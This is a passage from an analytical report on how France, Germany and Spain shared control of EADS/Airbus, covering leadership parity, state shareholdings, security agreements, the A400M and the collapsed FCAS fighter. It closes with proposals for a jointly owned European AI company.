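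Both countries had grounds for complaint. Merkel called the structure balanced and fair, but her aides and outside analysts thought Germany had won, according to the Mail & Guardian. Germans chaired the group and ran both Airbus and the group's finance department. A French union at Airbus accused Sarkozy of letting the Germans take over almost everything. But the group's chief executive was French, and for the first time the post was not shared.

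The need for national balance continued to limit Gallois. Behrens and Clouet report that he had to threaten to resign before the board would approve his reorganisation of EADS in 2008 and 2009. He again divided the senior posts among the French, Germans and Spanish. Insiders said a proposal to move the headquarters from Paris and Munich to Toulouse failed because they expected Germany to refuse.

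### Nationality in later appointments

In 2010 Gallois told FlightGlobal that EADS had moved on from Franco-German politics and now focused on business. In the same article, FlightGlobal predicted that Enders would succeed him and that Brégier would follow Enders at Airbus. Both appointments happened in 2012 and swapped the nationalities of the EADS and Airbus chiefs, as the 2007 agreement required. ATW's *EADS/Airbus management changes rooted in 2007 Sarkozy-Merkel deal* traces the appointments to that agreement.

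| From | Chairman | Chief executive of the group | Head of the airliner business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | Rüdiger Grube (German) | Louis Gallois (French) | Tom Enders (German) |
| June 2012 | Arnaud Lagardère (French) | Tom Enders (German) | Fabrice Brégier (French) |
| April 2013 | Denis Ranque (French) | Tom Enders (German) | Fabrice Brégier (French) |
| April 2019 | Denis Ranque (French) | Guillaume Faury (French) | Guillaume Faury (French) |
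| April 2020 | René Obermann (German) | Guillaume Faury (French) | Guillaume Faury (French) |
| January 2026 | René Obermann (German) | Guillaume Faury (French) | Lars Wagner (German) |

The years since 2013 are a better test of whether nationality still matters, because the old shareholder pact had ended by then. When Faury replaced Enders in April 2019, Frenchmen held all three posts, which the earlier rules would hardly have allowed. But the board had already chosen a German, Obermann, to become chairman a year later. When Faury gave up direct control of the airliner business in 2024, it went to two Germans in turn, Christian Scherer and then Wagner.

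With so few appointments, a Frenchman and a German could often have held the two top posts by chance. But no one from outside France and Germany has held any of the three posts since 2007, although Airbus has large operations in Spain and Britain and sells all over the world. Nationality evidently still influences the choice, but Airbus no longer needs two people in the same job to satisfy France and Germany.

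### Was parity necessary, and did it cause the crisis?

Bodo Uebber, the Daimler executive who succeeded Grube as chairman in 2009, said in FlightGlobal that EADS "was only possible" with a balance in both shareholdings and management. He represented a shareholder that had helped design the system, but the history supports his claim about ownership. Aérospatiale's fear of a stronger partner had reportedly helped defeat the earlier plan for an Airbus company, and DaimlerChrysler would not accept a dominant French state.

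Le Grand and Ries were more critical in June 2007, tracing two structural weaknesses, rigid shareholdings and the lack of coherent management, to the way the founders had created EADS. Gallois agreed about the management. He told FlightGlobal that EADS had suffered from having two chief executives, two chairmen and a split board, and called the 2007 change "a lesson learned".

These views conflict less than they seem to, because parity in ownership and in management were separate arrangements. Equal stakes and mutual vetoes protected each side against a takeover by the other. Matching posts and reporting across nationalities added little to that protection, but they affected the daily work of many managers. The 2007 agreement removed the paired top posts but kept the equal stakes and the most important vetoes. Neither country left, so by then, at least, the partnership did not depend on having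 two chief executives.

The founders may have needed paired leaders in 2000, because the French and German firms had only just merged and each side might have refused to put its factories under a single chief executive from the other country. But they could have limited paired leadership to a fixed period, as they did with Spain's three-year veto over CASA. Instead, the first pair's terms ended in 2005 with no agreed way to move to a single leader, and the owners spent months choosing a second pair while the A380's wiring problems were emerging.

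## How the governments cut their shareholdings and what control they kept

The 2007 agreement ended paired leadership at EADS but left the shareholder pact and its mutual vetoes in force. In 2013 the pact ended and the industrial partners sold their shares. The three governments kept minority stakes, and ordinary investors own most of the company.

### Who owned the company from 2000 to 2026

The French and Spanish governments own less of the company than they did in 2000, but the German government owns more. It had no shares at the start, when DaimlerChrysler held the whole German stake.

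| Date | French state | French private partners | German public bodies | German private partners | Spanish state | Three states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | 16.1% | 15.0% | 0% | 32.7% | 5.5% | 21.6% |
| February 2007 | 15% | 15%, half of it already sold for later delivery | 3% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 23.5% |
| Early December 2012 | 15% | 7.5% | about 3% | about 19% | 5.4% | about 23% |
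| Ceilings agreed in December 2012 | 12% | none | 12% | none | 4% | 28% |
| 2026 | 10.9% | 0% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.1% | 25.8% |

France and Spain have sold shares, but Germany has bought more than they sold, so the three states together now own a larger part of the company than when it was founded.

The French and German governments now hold almost equal stakes. The investor page *Airbus Group SE (AIR)* lists 85,459,843 shares for the French state's holding company and 85,410,619 for KfW, the German state development bank. The difference of 49,224 shares, worth about €8 million, looks like a tenth of a percentage point only because of rounding. The largest private investor, the American fund manager Capital Research, holds 9.9 percent, nearly as much as either government.

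The change looks much larger when measured by the votes the partners cast together. In 2000 the pact's joint vote covered 65.5 percent of the shares. AFM's *EADS Participations BV*, an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register, lists 472 million votes for the pact's holding company in November 2006, or about 58 percent. By December 2012 the block had fallen to 373 million votes, about 45 percent, according to the AFM entry for SOGEADE, the French partners' company. The block now holds at most 25.8 percent, the three states' combined share. Public ownership hardly changed over these years, but the private companies that had voted with the governments left the block.

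### How the industrial owners left

BAE Systems was the first to sell. It had a contractual right to make EADS buy its 20 percent of Airbus, at a price set by an independent bank if the two could not agree. BAE used this right in June 2006, days before EADS announced the second A380 delay. The bank, Rothschild, valued the stake at €2.75 billion, well below what BAE had hoped. BAE's shareholders accepted the price in October, and EADS became the sole owner of Airbus. Britain gave up its share of the ownership but kept the wing factories, as it had in 1969.

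DaimlerChrysler had cut its stake in EADS to 22.5 percent in April 2006 and wanted to sell more. The German government insisted that the shares stay in German ownership, but no German industrial company was eager to take them. In February 2007 DaimlerChrysler solved this by transferring the economic interest in 7.5 percent of EADS to a consortium called Dedalus. It kept the votes on the whole 22.5 percent, so the balance with France did not change. Banks and insurers held 60 percent of Dedalus, and public bodies held 40 percent. The public bodies were KfW and institutions from German states, several of which had Airbus plants.

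The German state thus first became a part-owner, with an indirect interest of about 3 percent. Although the German side had objected on principle to a state shareholder in 2000, its government was now paying to preserve parity because private German investors would not do so alone. When Daimler, as the carmaker was by then called, prepared to sell another 7.5 percent in 2011, the government again found no private buyer and arranged for KfW to buy the stake.

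Lagardère had also sold half of its holding. Neither company had a strong industrial reason to stay, since Daimler made cars and Lagardère was concentrating on media. Each was at EADS mainly as a private shareholder representing its country. The pact needed one on each side, so their departure raised the question of whether the governments would take over their votes or give up the system.

### The merger that Germany stopped

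Tom Enders, the new chief executive of EADS, tried to settle that question by merging the company with BAE Systems. The two companies confirmed on 12 September 2012 that they were in talks. EADS was strong in airliners and BAE in defence, particularly in the United States. Together they would have had annual sales of roughly €70 billion and more than 200,000 employees.

EADS shareholders would have owned 60 percent of the combined business and BAE shareholders 40 percent. Both companies would have kept their stock market listings while operating as one group. France, Germany and Britain would each have received a special share with limited rights, mainly to prevent an unwanted takeover. These shares would have replaced the old pact and the British government's special share in BAE.

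A stake in EADS would have shrunk to 60 percent of its size in the merged group. France's 15 percent would have become 9 percent and Lagardère's 7.5 percent would have become 4.5 percent. If France had bought Lagardère's shares, it would have held 13.5 percent. Each government looked at these numbers differently:

- Britain wanted French and German holdings to stay too small to direct the company. The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, said publicly that Britain would use its special share to veto the merger if its conditions were not met. BAE also did sensitive work for the American military, which would have been wary of foreign state owners.
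- France insisted on keeping about 9 percent and would not rule out buying more.
- Germany wanted a stake equal to France's, along with guarantees for German jobs and sites. It also wanted an important headquarters. The plan put the airliner business in Toulouse and the defence business in Britain, and left Munich with neither.

Chancellor Angela Merkel told the French president, François Hollande, on 9 October that she opposed the merger. The companies ended their talks the next day, when a deadline under British takeover rules expired. They blamed the failure on government interests that they could not reconcile. Enders told employees that he had not expected such resistance from the German government.

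Merkel blocked the merger with very little formal power as a shareholder. German public bodies owned about 3 percent of EADS, and Daimler controlled the votes. But the companies needed her government to accept a special share and give up the protection of the old pact. Germany was also one of their largest defence customers, and Daimler was unlikely to vote against Berlin on such a question. A government can evidently block a company's merger while owning little of the company, if the company depends on that government in several ways.

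Merkel's refusal was enough to end the merger talks, but they might have failed anyway. Britain and France had not agreed on a limit for state holdings, and Invesco, BAE's largest shareholder, had attacked the terms.

### The settlement of December 2012

Eight weeks later the governments accepted much of what Enders had wanted from the merger. EADS (2012) announced on 5 December that the pact would end and the three governments would replace it with a narrower agreement among themselves. Lagardère and Daimler would be free to leave. AIN's *EADS Cleans Up Its State Shareholder Act* (2012) reported that France and Germany gave up their vetoes over key decisions.

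France and Germany could each hold at most about 12 percent of the company, and Spain about 4 percent. If one of them sold shares, the others had the right to buy them before outsiders, which made it easier to keep the shares in public hands. France had to place the shares above its limit with a Dutch foundation that could not vote, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012).

The total of 28 percent also kept the governments just below the 30 percent at which Dutch law normally obliges shareholders acting together to bid for the whole company. AFM's *The French Government* lists 125 million shares but 244 million votes for France on 2 April 2013, about 29.4 percent of all votes, presumably because the regulator counted the votes of all three governments.

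No shareholder other than the French, German and Spanish states may hold more than 15 percent of the shares or votes, alone or with allies. An investor who exceeds the limit has to sell the excess, which Airbus' *Registration Document 2013* calls mandatory disposal. The company's articles exempt the three states because together they hold more than 15 percent. The rule prevents a foreign company or government from gradually building a controlling stake, without requiring France or Germany to own half of EADS.

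A committee of the board would replace the shareholders in proposing directors. At least eight of the twelve directors had to be independent, and no shareholder or group of directors would have a veto.

A majority of the directors and two-thirds of the executive committee had to be citizens of European Union countries. No rule reserved posts for the French or the Germans, so the two countries no longer had formal parity in management.

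The three states agreed that if any one of them asked, all three would vote against changes to certain of the new governance rules. Changing the company's articles takes at least two-thirds of the votes cast, so the states, with 25.8 percent of the shares, can block a change on their own when holders of no more than about 77 percent of the shares vote. EADS was right that no single shareholder had a veto, but each government can call on the votes of all three to protect these rules.

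Shareholders were to vote on the plan on 27 March 2013, and Airbus expected it to take effect on 28 March or 2 April. The parties made an exception to the ban on early sales at Spain's request, so that Spain could sell up to 1.15 percent of the company by 9 April and come close to its target of 4 percent.

Lagardère and Daimler sold their EADS shares faster than the plan required. Lagardère (2012) had expected to sell most of its 7.5 percent through a share buy-back, in which EADS would buy its own shares and cancel them. In April 2013 both companies sold all their remaining shares, for more than €2 billion each.

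The buy-back also explains why neither France nor Germany holds 12 percent. KfW and the other German public bodies were to own 10.2 percent. If EADS had cancelled 15 percent of its shares, as the plan allowed, that holding would have grown to 12 percent of the smaller total (10.2 ÷ 0.85). According to Airbus' *General information*, EADS cancelled only 6.4 percent in 2013, or 53.2 million shares, which raised the German stake to about 10.9 percent. France wanted an equal stake, so it reduced its own to the German level. It has disposed of 39.6 million shares since April 2013, almost a third of what it then owned.

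### What the state security agreements protect

Governments also had concerns that a shareholding does little to address. EADS made parts of France's nuclear deterrent, as well as military equipment for Germany, and any owner might sell these businesses or appoint unsuitable managers to run them. France and Germany therefore each signed a *state security agreement*, a contract that gives a government specified rights over sensitive defence assets however many shares it owns. Spain did not get an equivalent in the 2012 settlement.

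| Right | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military assets sit in a separate national defence company | Yes | Yes |
| The government must consent to three outside directors of that company | Yes | Yes |
| Two of those three also sit on the main Airbus board | Yes | Yes |
| Veto over a transfer of the ballistic missile business, and an option to buy it in certain cases | Yes | No |
| Consultation and first refusal on shares in Dassault Aviation | Yes, under a separate agreement | No |

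The first clause keeps the assets identifiable. If radar software or missile designs were scattered through a large group, a government would struggle to identify what a buyer was acquiring, or to take the assets back. A separate company has its own board and accounts. The government's rights apply to that company, so the rest of the group can operate without the same restrictions.

The second clause lets the government reject an outside director it does not trust, but not choose one itself. A director appointed by a government might pass on its instructions, while one it has merely accepted has no duty to do so. Candidates must also come from outside the company's management, which gives the government some assurance that they will not put the group's convenience above national security.

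The third clause links the defence companies to the group. The main board's twelve members include two directors approved by France and two approved by Germany. Airbus states in its governance report that the board must take account of the company's commitments under both agreements when it proposes directors to the shareholders. Each government therefore has a say over two seats, although neither has delegates on the board.

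France's rights over its missile business are older and stronger. The French state can oppose a transfer of the business that makes its submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and it can buy that business if, for instance, an outsider acquires more than 15 percent of the whole Airbus group. ArianeGroup, which Airbus and the French engine maker Safran own equally, now does much of this work.

The Dassault clause covered EADS's large stake in Dassault Aviation, which builds France's Rafale fighter. EADS promised to consult the French state before voting at Dassault's shareholder meetings and to offer the state its Dassault shares first if it sold them. In effect, France kept a say over its fighter maker without owning the stake itself.

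None of these clauses covers jobs, factories or the division of work, so a government cannot use them to stop Airbus from closing an ordinary plant or moving an assembly line. But France and Germany would keep these rights even if they sold all their shares. The planners of a joint AI laboratory might want similar rights over model weights.

Security no longer depends on the shares, but the governments have other reasons to keep them. Together, they can defend the governance rules. Shareholders with 10 percent can also call a meeting, according to Airbus' *Annual General Meetings*. France and Germany can each do this alone, but either would lose the right if it sold another 0.8 percent of the company. Each government would also have received roughly €256 million of the €2.4 billion that Airbus distributed to its shareholders in 2025.

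### How the board decides now

The board delegates daily management to the chief executive and keeps a list of decisions for itself. Airbus' *Powers* divides these decisions into two groups. One group needs only a simple majority and includes approving strategy, the yearly budget, members of the executive committee and investments above €300 million. It also includes opening an important new site or moving existing work, which needed every partner's agreement under the consortium.

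The board needs a qualified majority to appoint or dismiss the chairman or chief executive, move the headquarters, enter a strategic alliance, or approve an investment or sale above €800 million. At least ten directors must take part. If fewer attend, the board can call a second meeting, at which eight are enough.

If all four directors approved by France and Germany boycotted the first meeting, it would fail, but the other eight could hold the second without them. Under the 2007 rules, by contrast, either side could hold up a major decision for as long as it liked.

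The rules do not guarantee that nationality no longer matters, and every chair up to and including René Obermann was French or German. Airbus' *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM* (2026) announced in April that Amparo Moraleda, a Spanish director, would succeed him on 1 October.

### How much influence remains

On the day the parties signed the 2012 agreement, Enders, who had campaigned for it, said that managers would run operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders or shareholder concerts". Governments have several ways to influence Airbus that do not depend on shares, and the agreement left them all in place.

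A government that lends money for a new aircraft can attach conditions about where the work goes. Germany tried this with the A350, holding back about €600 million of a promised €1.1 billion because it wanted firmer commitments to German sites. In 2013 the company gave up the rest of the loan rather than accept the conditions, which the early consortium could not have afforded to do.

Airbus is in a stronger position today. Its *Financial Statements 2025* reports €27 billion in cash and securities. Interest on the older government loans came to €140 million in 2025, less than a fifth of the company's interest expense. KfW, which holds Germany's shares, has also lent the company money, but only €112 million of that loan was outstanding, compared with about €7 billion in bonds. A finance ministry would struggle to threaten a borrower with so many alternatives. But Airbus took a €3 billion loan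 from the European Investment Bank in 2026, which suggests that it still values public money when the terms are good.

**Orders.** Governments are the main customers for military aircraft and satellites. Defence and space provided 18 percent of Airbus's revenue in 2025 and only 8 percent of the value of its outstanding orders, so airlines matter far more to the group as a whole than defence ministries do. But within the defence business, a few orders from two shareholders, France and Spain, can affect how busy the A400M military transport's assembly line is. In late 2025, Airbus agreed with the European procurement agency OCCAR to bring forward seven A400M deliveries to the two countries, while warning that too few orders might affect production.

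A government can stop Airbus from delivering military equipment by refusing an export licence for any important part that comes from its territory. Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and Airbus recorded a charge of €221 million the following year because it could not complete work there as planned. Britain has this power too, even though it owns no shares. British customs officials are investigating whether Airbus broke British export rules, although the company does not expect a material cost. Licensing is probably the strongest power governments have over the defence business, and they would keep it even if they sold every share.

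Informal pressure is the hardest form of control to measure, because a successful private warning leaves no trace. Merkel's refusal in 2012 is the clearest case, but it happened before the reform. A later episode suggests that such pressure may have weakened. In October 2025 Airbus signed a memorandum to merge its satellite business with those of the Italian firm Leonardo and Thales, whose takeover the German side had once rejected. Airbus is to own 35 percent of the new company and the other two 32.5 percent each, and it could start work in 2027 if regulators approve.

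The old German objection did not prevent the agreement, which suggests that Airbus managers have more freedom than they had under the pact. But they have used it to create another partnership of near-equals, in which the three firms plan to share control under a "balanced governance structure". In its existing joint ventures, including ArianeGroup and the missile maker MBDA, Airbus needs the consent of all its partners for every important decision. It also still builds regional aircraft with Leonardo through ATR, which is a GIE, the legal form that Airbus itself abandoned in 2001. National governments have lost their vetoes over the parent company, but some of the most sensitive European programmes remain in businesses that no single partner can direct.

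## Joint military aircraft: the A400M and the failed Franco-German fighter

As shareholders, the French, German and Spanish governments now leave most of Airbus's business to its managers. They have far more say over military aircraft, because they are also the customers. They decide what an aircraft must do and how many to buy, and they expect work for factories in their countries in return. Seven governments bought the A400M transport aircraft on these terms, and it arrived years late and cost more than they had agreed to pay. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to include a fighter for France, Germany and Spain, but France and Germany abandoned the fighter in June 2026.

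### An airline's contract for a military aircraft

The seven countries ordered 180 A400Ms on 27 May 2003, as EADS's *Final Go-Ahead for A400M Military Airlifter* (2003) announced. OCCAR, the European procurement agency, signed for the buyers. The seller was Airbus Military, owned by two EADS subsidiaries, a Turkish partner and a Belgian partner. The aircraft had to carry about 30 tonnes, twice the load of the American C-130J, and still land on rough airstrips.

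The governments were tired of military programmes that overran, so they tried to buy the A400M as an airline would. One contract covered both development and production, at a fixed price of about €20 billion in 1998 money, or €110 million per aircraft. People in the programme called this "eyes on, hands off". *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M* (Masseret and Gautier, 2009), a report for the French Senate, explains that the governments could monitor the company and fine it for delays, but not interfere in how it ran the programme. In return, they would owe heavy penalties if they withdrew.

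A fixed price is reasonable when the manufacturer knows roughly what the product will cost. The A400M needed a new airframe, a new engine and new navigation systems, and a delay to any one of them would delay the aircraft. Masseret and Gautier calculate that if each had an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent.

The contract allowed about six and a half years before the first delivery, while EADS's own comparison showed that military transports usually take 10 to 15 years. A preliminary study of the technical risks would have cost an estimated $500 million. Airbus Military says the governments refused to pay for it. The senators add that the company thought it already had the expertise and saw no need for the study.

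These terms came out of six years of bargaining among the governments. Britain needed aircraft from 2004 and kept threatening to leave. Germany was short of money and pressed for a low price, Spain wanted to prove that its industry could run a large military programme, and France wanted to advance European defence and keep all the partners in the programme. The governments met most of these demands by passing the risk to the company. A later Senate report, *Le suivi de l'A400M* (Auban, Reiner and Gautier, 2012), concludes that for once the states had negotiated too well.

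### Orders, work and a European engine

| Country | Aircraft ordered in 2003 | Share of orders | Main work on the airframe | Share of engine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60 | 33.3% | Main fuselage, vertical tail | MTU, 22.2% |
| France | 50 | 27.8% | Forward fuselage, centre of the wing, civil systems | Snecma, 32.2% |
| Spain | 27 | 15.0% | Final assembly, horizontal tail | ITP, 20.6% |
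| Britain | 25 | 13.9% | Wings | Rolls-Royce, 25.0% |
| Turkey | 10 | 5.6% | Fuselage sections, wing parts, wiring | None |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 8 | 4.4% | Leading edges and moving parts of the wings | None |

The contract had a "work allocation" clause rather than a fair-return clause, though Masseret and Gautier consider the two very close. The ownership of Airbus Military also suggests that shares were based on orders. Turkey ordered 10 of the 180 aircraft, or 5.56 percent, and its manufacturer TAI owned 5.56 percent of the company. The Belgian partner, Flabel, owned 4.44 percent, which matches the eight aircraft for Belgium and Luxembourg.

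If ordering more aircraft brings a country more of the work, its government has a reason to order more than it needs. Germany originally signed up for 75 A400Ms, more than its armed forces were thought to require, and the German parliament later approved only 60. The senators ask why the government had wanted so many but do not answer. A plausible reason is that it wanted more of the work, though Germany also asked to build the wings and did not get that work.

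Politics had a clearer influence on the choice of engine. DW's *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own* (2003) reports that Airbus managers at first preferred Pratt & Whitney Canada, whose bid was 20 percent lower than that of Europrop, a consortium of four European firms. EADS gave Europrop time to cut its price and then chose it. European governments, led by France, had reportedly put strong pressure on EADS. France owned Snecma, one of the four firms. EADS's official announcement, *A400M Engine Decision* (2003), attributes the choice to a "full and thorough evaluation" and does not mention the governments.

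Europrop divided the engine among its four members but put none of them in charge. This left some firms responsible for technology or safety procedures they had not mastered. Auban and colleagues blame the division on fair return, the principle that each country's firms get work in proportion to its orders. But the firms' shares did not closely match the orders. Germany was the largest customer, yet the German firm MTU had a smaller share of the engine than Snecma or Rolls-Royce, although Rolls-Royce did some of its work in Germany. National politics seems to have determined which firms took part more than how much work each one did.

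The worst problem was the software that controls the engine. The A400M had to meet civil safety rules to use ordinary air routes, and these rules require a manufacturer to document how it wrote and checked its software. Europrop had not followed the civil procedures. The aircraft could not fly without approved engine software, and its first flight, planned for January 2008, slipped by about two years. In June 2007 Europrop finally put Snecma and Rolls-Royce in charge.

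The delay had other causes besides the choice of a European engine, which was perhaps not the main one. Pratt & Whitney, too, would have had to design a new engine. In *L'Airbus militaire A400M sur le «chemin critique» de l'Europe de la défense*, Gautier and Masseret (2009) think the aircraft would probably have been late even if the engine had been ready, because some navigation requirements were beyond existing technology. They also report in their summary that the empty aircraft was 12 tonnes heavier than planned.

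EADS made serious mistakes of its own. It treated the A400M as an airliner "painted green", while the A380 took most of its managers' attention. It also gave Airbus Military conflicting roles. As a subsidiary, it had to obey Airbus, but as head of the programme, it had to get Airbus factories to work for it. EADS had chosen this structure partly to recognise Spain's leading role in military transport aircraft. Alberto Fernandez, who ran Airbus Military, objected and resigned in 2002. The structure lasted until December 2008, when Louis Gallois, then head of EADS, moved the whole military transport business into Airbus.

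The governments buying the A400M were no better organised. Other joint programmes had a lead government, as Britain was for the Meteor missile, but the A400M had none. OCCAR had to consult the member states even on whether the engine needed a propeller brake, and any decision that affected costs had to be unanimous. The governments had promised not to interfere, but they still slowed the programme whenever OCCAR needed an answer from them.

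### The rescue and its dependence on exports

Development problems became public in 2007, when EADS set aside €300 million for losses (AIN, 2009). In January 2009, EADS announced that the first delivery would be at least three years late. Britain threatened to pull out, and Germany at first refused to renegotiate. The governments could have held EADS to the contract, but that would have weakened a company their own armed forces and factories depended on.

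EADS and the governments buying the A400M agreed on the main terms of a rescue in March 2010 (EADS 2010). The formal contract amendment followed on 7 April 2011. Auban and colleagues put the total cost overrun at €6.2 billion, of which EADS bore about two-thirds.

| Part of the rescue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overrun borne by EADS | €4.2 billion |
| Overrun borne by the governments through a higher price | €2.0 billion, or about €11 million per aircraft |
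| Penalties for delay that the governments waived | €1.2 billion |
| Money the governments advanced, repayable from export sales | €1.5 billion |

The last item, €1.5 billion, worked much like a launch loan. If exports failed, the governments would not get it back and would have paid €3.5 billion extra in all, on top of giving up the penalties. To limit the cost, Germany turned seven of its orders into options and Britain turned three. The new contract also doubled the maximum penalty for further delays and linked payments to progress in production.

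The first A400M delivery was set for March 2013, about three and a half years late. That was still only ten years after the contract, and Auban and colleagues write that comparable military programmes have never taken fewer than twelve. Much of the delay therefore came from a schedule that was unrealistic from the start. Airbus told the Assemblée nationale in the 2024–25 session that no country could have produced such a capable transport aircraft alone.

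Each partner could also hurt the others by refusing an export licence for its own parts. Spain assembles the A400M, for example, but cannot sell one without the German fuselage. Janes reported that Guillaume Faury, the Airbus chief executive, said the company had lowered its export expectations for the A400M and taken an additional charge, partly because of Germany's ban on arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The programme's added charges in 2019 came to €1.2 billion, though Faury did not say how much was due to the ban. The ban also affected the other governments, because they had all advanced money that Airbus would repay from exports. A partner that objects to a buyer on moral grounds may think this loss justified, but the other partners share it.

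### Who would lead the fighter

The A400M partners at least agreed on who would build the aircraft, which the FCAS partners never did for their fighter. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017. The fighter was to exchange data with drones flying alongside it over a secure network, the "combat cloud". *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that the whole system would have cost about €100 billion.

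Dassault Aviation, which represented France, had designed the Rafale fighter on its own and expected to lead the design of the new one. Airbus's fighter experience came mostly from the Eurofighter, which it builds with British and Italian firms. The lead designer decides how the main parts fit together, chooses many of the suppliers and settles technical disputes. The firm with this role would also be better placed to design the next fighter.

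When Spain joined France and Germany, the three countries were to share the work in equal thirds. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it would get two-thirds of the work and Dassault, the other main manufacturer, would get one-third. Dassault feared it would be held responsible for an aircraft it did not control. If Dassault had dominated the project, Germany and Spain would have paid for two-thirds of the fighter while their engineers took instructions from a French firm. Both concerns were reasonable, and no split of the work could have satisfied both sides.

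Control of know-how made a compromise harder. A lead designer needs detailed knowledge of its partners' parts, and the partners need some of the lead designer's knowledge to repair and modify the aircraft themselves. If Dassault shared what it had learned on the Rafale, it might help Airbus become a competitor. If it kept that knowledge to itself, Germany would depend on a French company for every important change. An ordinary merger removes this problem because one company then owns the knowledge, but Airbus and Dassault remained separate companies.

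The two countries also wanted different aircraft. France needs a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany needed neither capability, and openly doubted whether its air force would need a new piloted fighter at all. A carrier aircraft must be small enough for the deck and strong enough for hard landings, so Germany would have had to accept design limits for a capability it did not need. Better management could not have removed this difference, though the partners might have built two versions at greater cost.

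### The collapse and the search for new partners

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, stopped negotiating with Airbus about the fighter in April 2026, according to Grosswald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*. In early June, Merz and Macron concluded at a summit in Montenegro that they could not break the deadlock. German officials announced the end of the joint fighter on 8 June. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) reported that the programme had lasted nine years and cost €4 billion without producing a prototype.

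The governments hoped to continue some of the other work, including the combat cloud, under the FCAS name. Officials wanted to spare Macron from announcing the end of the whole project. But the dispute had already spread to the Eurodrone, a separate surveillance aircraft for which Dassault was supplying flight controls. Trappier said Airbus had told his company to leave that programme as well.

Within days Airbus presented an alternative. It leads "Team Gen 6", a group of eight companies that wants to build a largely German-led fighter. The other members are the European missile maker MBDA and six German firms (Space War, *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). A group of Spanish firms is working alongside them (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). Euronews' *Airbus-led consortium to launch German-backed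 fighter jet project after FCAS collapse* (2026) described the project as German-backed, but the companies still needed government money and asked Berlin to award the contracts by the second half of 2026.

By autumn Airbus was also considering the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter. Faury said on 28 October that Airbus could join, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). The German trade site aero.de reported in *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026) that the company did not want to be a junior partner. A junior role may be hard to avoid, since the three founders have already divided much of the leadership. In June the head of Leonardo, the Italian partner, had said that a new member would bring money and know-how but warned about the timing, according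 to Kington's *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (2026).

In November Italy supported full GCAP membership for Germany, while Britain was considering observer status, but opposition in Germany was growing. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) reported on 30 November that the works council at the Airbus site in Manching had rejected joining and wanted a national fighter that foreign partners could join later. Volker Mayer-Lay, who follows the air force for the German parliament, preferred a project with Spain and Sweden. Internal government documents also warned that Germany might get only a subordinate role in GCAP, so Germany still faced a dispute over leadership after losing its French partner.

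### Why airliners were easier to share

Both military programmes suggest that a joint project needs one organisation that can make technical decisions and be responsible for the result. Europrop's members recognised this when they put two firms in charge. The fighter's partners never made such a decision, and the project did not reach the prototype stage. Airbus had the same weakness on the A380, but its managers could impose a common design system after the wiring failure, while nobody on the fighter project had that authority over both Dassault and Airbus.

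A common owner makes such authority easier to establish, but it is not enough. EADS controlled most of Airbus Military and still organised the A400M badly, but it could bear €4.2 billion of the losses and reorganise the business without a rival firm's permission. A common owner is not strictly necessary either. Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter through separate national companies, and Auban and colleagues counted 563 aircraft on order in 2012. Separate owners, no agreed leader and incompatible requirements together probably did more damage to FCAS than any one of them would have done alone.

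The type of customer also mattered. An airline cares about price, fuel use and delivery dates, has no factory in Hamburg or Toulouse to protect, and can buy from Boeing if it dislikes what Airbus offers. Airbus compensated the airlines when the A380 was late, but the governments buying the A400M waived their penalties and paid more because they also wanted to preserve the supplier. This saved the A400M, but a company that expects a rescue has less reason to refuse an unrealistic contract.

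Governments can't learn how to organise a fighter programme from airliners, though. An airline in Asia can use the same A320 as one in Europe, while France's nuclear mission requires abilities that Germany does not want to buy. Military secrecy also limits what partners can tell one another, even if they trust each other commercially. Purely national weapons programmes often run late too. Masseret and Gautier call delay the rule in military procurement, so cooperation does not explain every overrun on a joint aircraft.

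The senators wanted to abandon fair return, the sharing of work by nationality, in defence, but noted that the European Space Agency manages it reasonably well. The agency has its own technical experts, knows its suppliers and has the power to adjust how it divides the work. OCCAR lacked that expertise and authority on the A400M, and had to go back to the governments for every important decision.

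## Proposals and projects for an AI counterpart to Airbus

Airbus began as a group of national firms that built one commercial product together. In AI, this arrangement has so far only been proposed, in most detail in an August 2025 policy brief. EFAI, the research laboratory that seven European governments are setting up, resembles CERN more than Airbus.

### A company of national laboratories

*Airbus for AI*, a brief by Tan and colleagues, including the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, proposes a "Public AI Company". The brief names ten possible members: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. Each country would put forward at least one national entity, which could be a private firm, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory, such as Japan's RIKEN.

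These entities would share *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns general patterns from vast amounts of text. They would also pool computers and experts, and sell one product under one brand. Each national entity would then adapt the common model to its own languages and data, and run it in local data centres. Some countries might do no pre-training. The brief compares them to national airlines such as Iberia, which buy and operate aircraft that others have built.

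Tan and colleagues prefer this to backing national champions because such firms compete with one another for customers and public money, and because foreign companies can buy them. They cite Silo AI, a Finnish firm that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $665 million in 2024. The champions also sell little. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent even in France.

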